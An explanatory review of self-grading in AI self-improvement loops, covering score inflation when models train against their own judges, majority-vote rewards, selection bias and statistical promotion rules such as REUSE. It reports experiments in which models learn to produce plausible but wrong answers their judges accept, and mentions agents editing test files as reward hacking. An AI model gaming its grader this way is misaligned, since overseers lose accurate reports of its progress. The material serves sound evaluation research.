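# Self-grading in AI self-improvement loops and the ranking of verification evidence

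## How a self-graded score rises while the work stays the same

A self-improvement loop is a process that uses an AI system's outputs or experience to propose changes to that system, and keeps some of the changes. They may affect the parameters a model learns in training, or the prompts, tools and code around it. To choose among them, the loop needs an evaluator, which is anything that turns an output or a changed system into a score, whether a proof checker, a test suite, a model or a person. In self-grading, the system that the loop is meant to improve, or a close copy of it, supplies the score that decides what to keep. For example, a language model can mark its own answers and train on those it passes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of research on self-improving systems, examined 90 studies whose authors call their own systems recursively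 self-improving, and in 20 of them the system's own judgment helped steer development. The practice is fairly common because it needs only computation and no answer key. But the score rises whether the answers become more correct or merely more acceptable to the marker.

### What counts as inflation

Suppose a judge, here a language model that reads an answer and accepts or rejects it, passes a share p of a system's answers, while a share EM of them is in fact correct. (EM stands for "exact match", the usual way of checking a final answer against a key.) The difference p − EM is the judge-truth gap. Self-grading inflation is a rise in this gap while the system optimizes against its own judge:

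inflation = (p − EM) after optimization − (p − EM) before it

Inflation is the amount by which the rise in the score exceeds the rise in accuracy. If a judge passes far too many answers from the start and its leniency doesn't change during the loop, the scores are too high throughout, but there is no inflation in this sense. Inflation can also occur while accuracy improves. If the score rises by twenty points and accuracy by five, fifteen points are inflation. Because EM is not available to the loop, detecting inflation requires an audit, meaning a measurement that played no part in choosing what to keep.

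Reward hacking is a broader notion that covers any system that collects reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. An agent that edits its own test files is reward hacking even if no model judges its answers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) instead treat reward hacking as the special case in which there is an explicit judge to game. They use "self-confirming loop" for the general case, in which generator and evaluator share weights and therefore share errors. The labels matter less than their observation that the general case can arise without anything in the loop trying to fool the judge, because selection by a faulty judge favors the outputs it overrates.

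Model collapse is a different problem from score inflation. The survey's main example is a result that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, which showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases at the tails of the distribution and degenerate. This can happen without a judge, and it is visible in the outputs. Stagnation is a third problem. In an experiment by DeVilling that the survey describes, models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent as the models rephrased their earlier work, but one step of external verification in the third round got them producing new information again. A stagnating loop may have a flat score, which reveals the problem, whereas score inflation looks like progress because the score rises.

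### The arithmetic of the pass rate

Two rates describe a judge of this kind: the share of right answers that it accepts (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate, FPR). Right answers make up EM of the total and contribute EM × TPR to the pass rate. Wrong answers make up the remainder and contribute (1 − EM) × FPR. Hence

p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR

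*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment on the subject. Before any training, the model answered 20.9% of questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted 96.4% of the right ones and 65.1% of the wrong ones. Right answers that passed therefore made up about 20.1% of all answers (0.209 × 0.964), and wrong answers that passed made up about 51.5% (0.791 × 0.651), for a total pass rate of about 71.6%. About seven in ten of the answers that passed were wrong.

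Subtracting EM from both sides gives the gap:

p − EM = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR)

The first term is the credit the judge gives to wrong answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from right ones. If training changes neither accuracy nor how the judge grades right answers, any change in the gap comes from the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Each one-point rise in that rate adds 1 − EM points to the gap, which is 0.8 points for a system that is wrong 80% of the time and 0.1 points for one that is wrong 10% of the time.

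The gap can never be larger than 1 − EM, because FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative. When the gap and EM are measured at the same time, no data could contradict this bound, since a judge cannot pass more than all of the answers. Zhou presents the bound as falsifiable, and it is if EM is the accuracy from *before* training, because a loop that lowered accuracy enough could then exceed it. The interesting empirical question is how close to the bound a loop will get.

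### Zhou's self-play experiment

Zhou used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then graded them without an answer key, under instructions to be strict. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with answers to the same question it had rejected, and trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. After two such rounds, Zhou audited the model on 1,319 test questions, using an answer key that had never appeared in a prompt or influenced the training.

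Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The final gap between the two was 0.735, and the maximum possible was 0.791.

Of the 0.735 gap that Zhou reports as the main result, 0.507 existed before training and optimization added about 0.23. The whole gap matters when interpreting the score, but only the added part reflects what the loop did and counts as inflation under the definition above. Longer training did not add much more. Over five rounds, on a subset of 128 test questions, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy moved by 0.024, which is within the variation between seeds.

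To test whether the answers or the grading had changed, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after self-play. On the 128-question subset, it accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so the answers had changed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rise was steeper, from 44 to 93 percent. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly presented but had faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than those that passed before, which suggests that the rise didn't come from padding, although language-model judges are known to favor long answers.

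DPO or the training questions might still have produced the same drift under any reward. To rule this out, Zhou ran the same algorithm on the same data, but with exact match as the reward instead of the judge's verdict. The gap then shifted by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, whereas rewarding the judge's verdict inflated the score by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. This is good evidence that the judge caused the inflation. There was also little to learn in this setting, since even a perfect grader raised accuracy by only three points, so self-grading missed only a small gain.

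To test whether other models would catch the errors, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had taken no part in the training, and to a panel of three model families that accepted an answer only if all three members did. Discrimination, in the last column, is TPR minus FPR, so a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate scores zero.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after self-play | Discrimination, before and after |
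|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.360 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

These figures come from a single seed, in which the effect was mild. Over three seeds, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 0.436 to 0.651. Llama seems to hold up best, but only in the middle column. Its acceptance of right answers also fell, from 0.75 to 0.65, and it ended up nearly as bad as the others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

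The panel fails because its members do not err independently. If they did, they would jointly accept about 47 percent of the wrong answers in this run, but they accepted 55 percent. All three respond to how plausible an answer looks, which Chen and colleagues' census classifies as a bias shared by graders across model families. Zhou proves that when judges respond to a common signal of this kind, no voting rule helps if an additional vote in favor never counts against an answer, because whatever makes every member more likely to accept also makes the panel more likely to accept. Using the panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41 to 73 percent and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel from 56 to 85 percent, while accuracy did not change.

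### Where the gap is small

Zhou deliberately lowered accuracy on grade-school arithmetic to 0.2 by switching off the models' reasoning and making them reply in a bare data format, to create room for error on a task they can otherwise do. With reasoning on, accuracy before self-play was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap afterwards was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model began at 0.893 and the gap was −0.041, meaning the judge was slightly too strict. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the training was brief. Self-grading can inflate scores but evidently does not always do so. A replication with Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge produced inflation in three of five seeds, where the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21, and none in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which judged its own work strictly.

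However, the gap can be small at high accuracy even when the judge is unreliable. In one run with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54 percent of the wrong answers after self-play, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. A self-improvement loop has to work on problems the system often gets wrong, and 1 − EM is large on those problems even if its average over an easy test set is small.

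Zhou's programming results also show this, without any suppression of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and hidden unit tests were used to check them. With one candidate per problem, the judge-truth gap was 0.20. When the model chose among sixteen of its own candidates, the gap rose to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent. This happened without any training. Some of the rise in the gap would occur even with an unbiased grader, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favors scores that are too high. But Qwen3-8B, which was better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, still reached a gap of 0.378 on the same candidates.

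### Committing to an answer first

Asking the judge to be careful does little to stop it from accepting wrong answers. Zhou told it to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, and it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers. Under the commit-first procedure, the judge can see the candidate answer throughout, but it must write down its own answer in a fixed form before comparing the two, and the candidate passes only if they match. This lowered the false-positive rate on the same 128 questions to 1.2 percent.

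A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solves 93 percent of these problems when allowed to reason, so the limit is 0.07. The judge's actual rate, 0.719, is about ten times that. It was supposed to recompute the answer, but it must have been taking its solution largely from the candidate it was grading.

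Zhou also hid the candidate answer from the grader entirely and used the resulting verdict as the training reward. Over three seeds and both rounds, none of roughly 380 wrong answers passed, but accuracy again stayed about the same. A grader that rejects wrong answers prevents the false rise in score, but does not by itself improve the model's ability.

This remedy was tested with a judge much more capable than the author it graded, a limitation that deserves more attention than Zhou gives it. The same model gets 21 percent of the problems right as author and 93 percent as judge, because only the author has to answer without reasoning. A system working at the limit of its ability has no such advantage over the work it grades. In the Gemma replication, the judge that solved the problem first could also use 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), against 256 for the judge that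 only read the answer, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation. In the programming experiment, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence with a far stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model wrote short Python programs in twelve batches of eight, and a search kept the best two of each batch to seed the next. Half of the score came from tests visible to the search and half from the judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored well but failed a hidden set of tests. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 of the 96 candidates did so in one run and 93 in another. The judge had located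 the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and praised it. Committing first reduced both counts to zero. On a task about parsing durations, however, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task accepted malformed input, and in one of the runs the search settled on programs with exactly the same hidden-test score as that solution.

Using a larger model did not prevent these errors. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one, and as an ordinary judge Haiku accepted only 4 bad candidates out of 96. Gozel therefore recommends having the judge attempt the tasks first and marking its attempts against checks it has not seen. The evidence is thin, since only two of the four tasks left any room for error, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the run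 records are public, and the finding is what one would expect from Zhou's argument about independent solvers.

### Rewards that reinforce confident mistakes

A model can grade itself without a judge that reads its answers. One popular method samples many answers to a question, treats the most frequent as correct, and rewards every answer that agrees with it. This uses the model's confidence, measured by how often its samples agree, as a proxy for correctness. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens under such rewards when the confident answer is wrong. The survey by Chen and colleagues bases its account of the self-confirming loop on this study.

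Suppose a model samples sixteen answers to a question, and each sample that matches the majority answer gets a reward. If ten samples agree on the correct answer, all sixteen are graded correctly. If ten agree on a wrong answer and four are correct, the ten are wrongly rewarded and the four wrongly get nothing, so fourteen of the sixteen rewards are mistaken. The share of mistaken rewards is zero when the majority is right, and when the majority is wrong it equals the majority's share plus the share of correct answers. The reward signal is therefore worst when the samples agree strongly on a wrong answer, which is also when the model is most confident.

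Tan and colleagues separate three properties of a reward: its noise (how far it is, on average, from the true reward), its coupling to the model's own answers, and its skew (whether its errors mostly reward wrong answers or mostly fail to reward right ones). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on synthetic arithmetic, using true rewards that they had corrupted in a controlled way. More noise lowered the model's final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. With noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Closer coupling helped on questions where the majority answer was right and hurt on questions where it was wrong.

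The harmful direction also seems to be the usual one. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, 60 to 65 percent of the errors of the three best consisted in accepting a wrong answer. (That share depends on how many wrong answers there were to accept, so it is only a rough indication.)

Tan and colleagues then moved to a realistic training setup. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six competition-style benchmarks. Its average accuracy before training was 25.7 percent. Training against true answers raised this to 38.9 percent, and training with majority vote raised it to 33.0 percent. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy fell to 13.4 percent, about half its starting level.

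So the work can get worse under self-grading, and with majority vote it can get better. But with majority vote, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8 to 47.1 percent, while with true answers it was 55.5 percent. The model seems to have become more consistent in both its right and wrong answers, and to have lost some correct answers that it used to find occasionally.

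The training algorithm helps explain why. These experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If fifteen of sixteen samples agree, each of the fifteen gets a normalized reward of about +0.26 and the other gets about −3.9, even though it may be the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows more generally that as agreement approaches unanimity, the normalized reward for the majority answer approaches zero and the penalty for a dissenting answer grows without limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, for a single question considered in isolation, training ends with the model giving its initially most likely answer with probability 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

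Actual training runs have come close to this. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a set of competition problems soon reached its limit, and accuracy leveled off with it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 steps, it answered "0" to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a rotating wheel, even though its working contained the correct result each time. All the samples agreed on "0", so each received the full reward.

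Tan and colleagues' remedy pools the votes of two models that train on different portions of the data. It reached 37.5 percent, close to the 38.9 percent obtained with true answers. Zhou's panels of judges accomplished nothing, probably because their members all read the same candidate. Tan's models each produce their own answers for the reward to compare, much as the commit-first judge does. Adding graders helps much more when each one attempts the problem separately than when they all judge the same attempt.

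Majority vote often improves a model even though it rewards confident mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the combined effect of many questions. Training adjusts one shared set of parameters on hundreds of questions at a time, and in the paper's measurements a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. If the errors on different questions push the parameters in unrelated directions, they cancel, and the correct votes determine how the model changes.

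They tested this by falsifying labels. Flipping up to 30 percent of the true rewards at random did not change the expected direction of the update. They then flipped 20 percent using a rule based on answer length, which was the same for every question. This reduced the cosine between the corrupted update and the true one to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. At about 31 percent, the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model away from the truth. On all five models they examined, the errors of majority vote behaved like the random flips.

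Wilson and colleagues still found inflation when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base. The gap between the vote-based reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, whereas it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in a parallel run with true labels. The model trained on votes did improve, and after twenty steps its majority answer was correct on 77.2 percent of held-out mathematics problems (ones not used in training), up from 74.7 percent. The model trained with true labels reached 84.5 percent. The runs were short, and the researchers warn that errors had already begun to accumulate slightly faster than expected by chance.

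This account also fits Zhou's result. A judge that favors plausible-looking answers does so on every question, so its errors share a direction and do not cancel. Wilson and colleagues measured one off-the-shelf reward model, a learned judge with this kind of preference, and found that its update was only slightly off the correct direction at the start of training, with a cosine of 0.982. They did not train against it, so we don't know how quickly a deviation of that size would build up.

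## How picking the best score inflates progress even with an unbiased grader

Random grading errors largely cancel when a model trains on hundreds of questions at once, but not when a loop scores several versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the grader errs upward as often as downward, the winning version is more likely than the others to have had an upward error, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The effect can occur even with unit tests that are right every time, because their scores are still noisy if there are few tasks or if the system's output varies from run to run.

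### A loop that improves nothing

In the paper containing their census, Chen and colleagues calculate how much progress a loop would report if none of its proposed changes helped. Their null loop scores a starting system on a fixed set of development tasks, then scores N proposed changes one at a time and accepts each one that beats the current version's score. They assume that all versions have the same true performance and that the errors in their scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so ties never occur.

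The number of accepted changes follows from a short argument. The loop accepts the i-th proposal only if it has the highest of the i + 1 scores so far. Since all versions are equally good, each of them is equally likely to hold that place, and the probability is 1/(i + 1). Hence

expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The record of such a loop would look like that of ordinary research, with several early successes and then diminishing returns.

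The reported gain is the highest of the N + 1 scores minus the starting score. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected reported gain is the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance error) times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws. For 99 proposals, that multiplier is 2.51.

If a system passes half of 200 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. A loop that tried 99 useless changes and picked the best score would therefore report a gain of about 9 points. With 1,000 useless changes it would report between 11 and 12, so most of the false gain comes from the first 99. Using four times as many tasks would halve the false gain. An audit on fresh tasks would show an expected gain of zero, if its errors were independent of which version won.

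The 9-point figure applies when each version is tested on its own sample of 200 tasks, but most loops test every version on the same ones. If those tasks happen to be easy, every version's score rises, so only the tasks on which versions differ can produce a lucky winner. Two unrelated versions that each pass half the tasks would differ on half of them. If every pair differs on only 10 percent, the correlation between their errors is 0.8, and the expected false gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it from 9 points to 4. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all scores are equal and the null loop accepts nothing.

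Small edits to a prompt should therefore inflate the score less than complete rewrites do. But real loops also base new proposals on earlier scores, which can push the false gain above the figure for independent errors. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the null loop as a reference point, not a bound.

### Evidence from real loops

*Third Eye* (2026), a study of successive updates to language models, measured this inflation directly on a small scale, using eight parent models. When the same outcomes were used to choose and score candidates, the overstatement was necessarily zero with one candidate, since there was nothing to choose from, and 2.09 points with three.

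The effect was much smaller in a larger experiment. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 104 hours to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on public data. The agents requested 255 full evaluations on a development suite of six tasks, and noticed that their best candidates tended to do worse when evaluated again. They repeated the evaluation for 23 of these candidates with new random seeds. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the mean of the later ones; chance alone would give about half. But the average difference was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1, while the suite score rose from about 16 to 66 over the campaign.

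Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks reveals only the luck that varies from run to run. A version may also be lucky enough to suit those particular tasks, and then it will do well on them every time. Athanor included a second suite, unknown to the agents, that tested the same abilities with different questions. The trained model closed 99 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the vendor's own instruction-tuned version on the development suite and 97 percent on the second suite, so neither kind of luck explains much of the gain.

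MedForge-RSI detects manipulated medical scans, and it writes notes and image-analysis tools for itself while its model weights stay fixed. Chen and Feng (*MedForge-RSI*, 2026) ran it in 49 configurations and report that the best single-run result often failed to replicate on a different stream of training images. The strongest configuration raised average accuracy on four sets of 200 test images from 75.0 to 84.4 percent. If all 49 had been equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would have scored about three points above the average, so luck could account for part of the rise. Luck could not account for all of the rise, because accuracy on undistorted scans in a separate set of 4,000 images also rose, from 76.5 to 87.9 percent.

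MedForge-RSI's rule for accepting changes does not require an improvement. The system first tests each proposal on the current round's 40 training images, where the number of correct answers must not fall, and then on 100 validation images, where it may fall by at most one. A change that alters no answers therefore passes both stages. At one point a bug in the scoring code made the current and proposed versions tie on every comparison, and every proposal passed for a day before anyone noticed.

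*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on six tasks in which they repeatedly revised the training data for a fixed model. In 23 of the 24 runs, the agent continued after reaching its best score, and 18 of those 23 runs ended on a lower score. The paper attributes this to weak revisions, but the count can't show that, because no later attempt can score higher than the best one. The other five runs could at most have tied their best score.

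Meng and colleagues also report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 runs, which they take as a sign that agents learn from feedback. This is weak evidence too. The runs had between 2 and 15 attempts, with a median of 4.5. If all the attempts within a run had been equally good, a later one would still have beaten the first by chance in about 16 runs or more, ignoring ties. The size of some gains is better evidence. One agent's model scored at most 15 percent on a mathematics competition for eight attempts and then jumped to 55 percent, a gain far too large to be luck.

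The researchers then evaluated the chosen models again on the same tasks. Across the twelve runs they compared this way, the new scores differed from the old by 3.89 points on average, with one falling from 64 to 52 percent and another rising from 48 to 53. The winner's curse predicts mostly falls, but these runs show only that the scores were noisy, which is when the curse can do harm.

### Reusing one benchmark

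The inflation can be greater when scores also guide what the loop tries next. Suppose someone answers 200 yes-or-no questions by coin flips, does this 100 times, and receives a score for each set of answers. The best set will score about 59 percent. If the person instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50 percent, then takes the majority answer to each question, the combined set will score about 71 percent. The person will still get only about half of any new questions right. Each score contained a little information about the answer key, and the vote combined it. A loop that builds each proposal on earlier high scorers can do something similar without anyone intending it.

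In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in *Science*, which lets researchers ask many questions of one test set even when each question depends on the previous answers. It draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting what an answer reveals about any single data point. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) devised a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

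The Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new one must be higher by at least the margin, so the Ladder can reveal only a limited number of scores, and leak only limited information, however many submissions arrive. For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). Under the rules then in use at Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, the error can grow with √k.

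In an attack designed to create as much bias as possible, accuracy deteriorated quickly under Kaggle's rules but only slightly under the Ladder. The Ladder protects less well if one participant holds several accounts. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem arises when several searches each get their own Ladder on the same tasks and then share what they learn.

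Actual competitors rarely behave like the attacker. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's ranking was statistically indistinguishable from Kaggle's. In 2019, Recht and colleagues examined ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years, and Roelofs and colleagues examined Kaggle competitions. Both of these larger studies found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. One likely reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so luck has less effect on which one scores best, as with the shared tasks above.

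It is less clear how far this reassurance extends to self-improvement loops, which can try far more variants and often use far fewer tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on the 60 tasks that guided its changes. Chen and colleagues note that its gains on two other coding benchmarks were only 10.0 and 13.3 points. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of problems, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

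### The REUSE promotion rule

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to self-improvement with a rule called REUSE. The rule is meant to prevent false promotions caused by choosing the luckiest of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and reusing a test set whose earlier results shaped the candidates. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it works as follows.

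1. Before the loop starts, the developer draws a random evaluation set of n tasks that has played no part in development. The proposer (the part of the loop that suggests changes) can use separate development data freely, but never sees scores or answers from the evaluation set.
2. In each round, the proposer offers K candidates. The rule compares each one with the current system and counts the tasks that only the candidate passes and those that only the current system passes. It ignores tasks on which both do equally well.
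3. It computes how likely a fair coin would be to favor the candidate at least this strongly. If the two systems disagree on 20 tasks and the candidate wins 18, the probability is about 0.0002.
4. The candidate passes if this probability falls below a threshold that depends on the round and on the number of earlier promotions. If several pass, the rule promotes the one with the largest measured gain. If none does, the current system stays.
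5. The proposer learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion. The rule also computes a cautious lower estimate of the gain and adds it to a running total, which it keeps from the proposer until the search ends.

The threshold comes from dividing a total error budget α, say 5 percent, among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison receives

δ = α · w · v / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

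where w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] spread the budget over rounds and promotions, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Part of δ goes to the coin test and the rest to the lower estimate of the gain.

The denominator corrects for adaptation. Since the proposer learns nothing from the evaluation set except past decisions, each possible history of decisions determines the next candidates without further information from that set. There are C(t − 1, p) · K^p such histories with p promotions, and K candidates to test after each. The rule accounts for all of these histories, so it covers whichever one occurs. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is then a real improvement on the population of tasks, and the total improvement is at least as large as the running total.

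"Improvement" here means a higher expected score from the loop's grader. If that grader is a judge with a growing judge-truth gap, REUSE can correctly certify that the judge will accept more answers, even if no more of them are correct.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on predicting forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and measured true gains on 50,000 examples that no method had used. The table gives the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. The overstatement is the final gain on the evaluation set minus the true gain.

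| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, in points | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the round, if above the current one | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| "Elite", a population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Separate significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Same test, with the error budget split evenly over the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
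| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

About one promotion in five was false under the two simplest rules. Yet keeping the highest score produced as good a final system as REUSE did, and overstated that system's gain by less than half a point. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped. The experiment also gives little evidence that adaptation was a problem, since splitting the error budget evenly makes no allowance for adaptation and still produced no false promotions.

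REUSE achieved much more than the even split, probably because it uses more of its budget early. With α at 5 percent and half of δ going to the coin test, its threshold in the first round is 25 times as lenient as the even split's. By the seventh round without a promotion, its threshold is stricter than the even split's.

### The cost in missed improvements

This growing strictness is the drawback of the guarantee. Under the same settings, with eight candidates per round, a first-round candidate that wins every task on which the systems disagree needs at least 11 such wins to pass. In round 100, after three promotions, it needs 53. If the evaluation set has 200 tasks and the systems disagree on a tenth of them, a candidate can win at most 20. It could pass in the first round by winning 18 of those 20, a measured gain of 8 points, but in round 100 it could not pass even by winning all 20.

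Sun and colleagues used ten to fifty times as many evaluation examples as that, which is easy when each example is a row of data but harder when each takes an agent an hour. Even with 2,000 examples, REUSE made 3.2 promotions per run, while the simplest rule made more than ten that were real improvements. Making fewer promotions lost REUSE little on the forest task, because a few large changes gave nearly all the available gain, but it would lose more in a loop that progresses by many small steps.

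Some of the strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues show that, for a class of threshold-based promotion rules, the threshold must rise at a comparable rate, or an adaptive proposer will eventually get a false promotion. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead relaxes the goal by tolerating losses smaller than a chosen margin and keeping the rate of worse errors within a budget.

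Small gains also become harder to confirm as a system approaches a perfect score. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that change their own prompts, tools and code around a fixed model. Their first rule accepts a change only if its gain on tasks the agent used to fail exceeds the largest loss the rule permits on tasks it used to pass, with an allowance for measurement error. Once few failures remain, no gain can be large enough, so the rule rejects even real improvements. Measuring each change's actual losses raises the score at which this happens, but confirming each smaller gain may require more evaluation. Under REUSE, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks if the systems disagree equally often.

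## When a model can usefully check its own work

Even a statistically sound rise in a grader's score is useful only if the grader can tell better work from worse. There is good reason to think a model can do this for its own work, since many problems are easier to check than to solve. In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 may take many attempts, but checking that 7 × 3 − 2 equals 19 is quick. A model that often fails to find such an expression may still recognize one, and then its verdicts contain information that its first answers lack.

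### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantified this idea in *Mind the Gap* as the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, the gap is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the paper's example, a model answers a question five times and gets it right three times, for an accuracy of 60 percent. It then accepts three of those answers, two of which are right, for an accuracy of 66.7 percent. The gap is therefore 6.7 points.

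The judge-truth gap measures how far a score overstates accuracy, whereas the generation-verification gap measures what one gains by using the verdicts. With the symbols used earlier, the accuracy among accepted answers is EM × TPR / p. Subtracting EM and substituting the formula for p gives

generation-verification gap = EM × (1 − EM) × (TPR − FPR) / p

The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, even if it is lenient. Before training, 28 percent of the answers that Zhou's arithmetic model accepted were right, compared with 21 percent of all its answers, so keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. After self-play, the same filter would have raised it by about 1 point.

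Song and colleagues measured the gap on Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not yet had any instruction training. These models were released in 2024 or earlier and are now several generations old. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap on grade-school mathematics. Among larger models, and with some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute.

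The task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41 percent correctly, presumably because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 8.8 percent, but about 26 percent of the solutions it accepted were right. The smaller models gained nothing on sudoku because they could not carry out the check, even though checking a finished grid is trivial for a computer program.

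### Training on the model's own verdicts

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Later papers cite the method as RLSR. The judge saw only the final answer, so the trained model's explanations could not affect its verdict. A program that evaluates the expressions recorded the judge's errors but did not contribute to the reward. With three of the four judging prompts, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its reward diverged from its true success rate. The fourth and most explicit prompt did not lead to this failure. Training with it improved performance by about 20 percent over the baseline, similar to the gain from training on the program's verdicts.

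The reward did not use an answer key, but outside information still affected it through the prompt. The researchers revised the prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they could count only because they had the program. Someone without such a program would have seen all four scores rise without knowing which one to trust.

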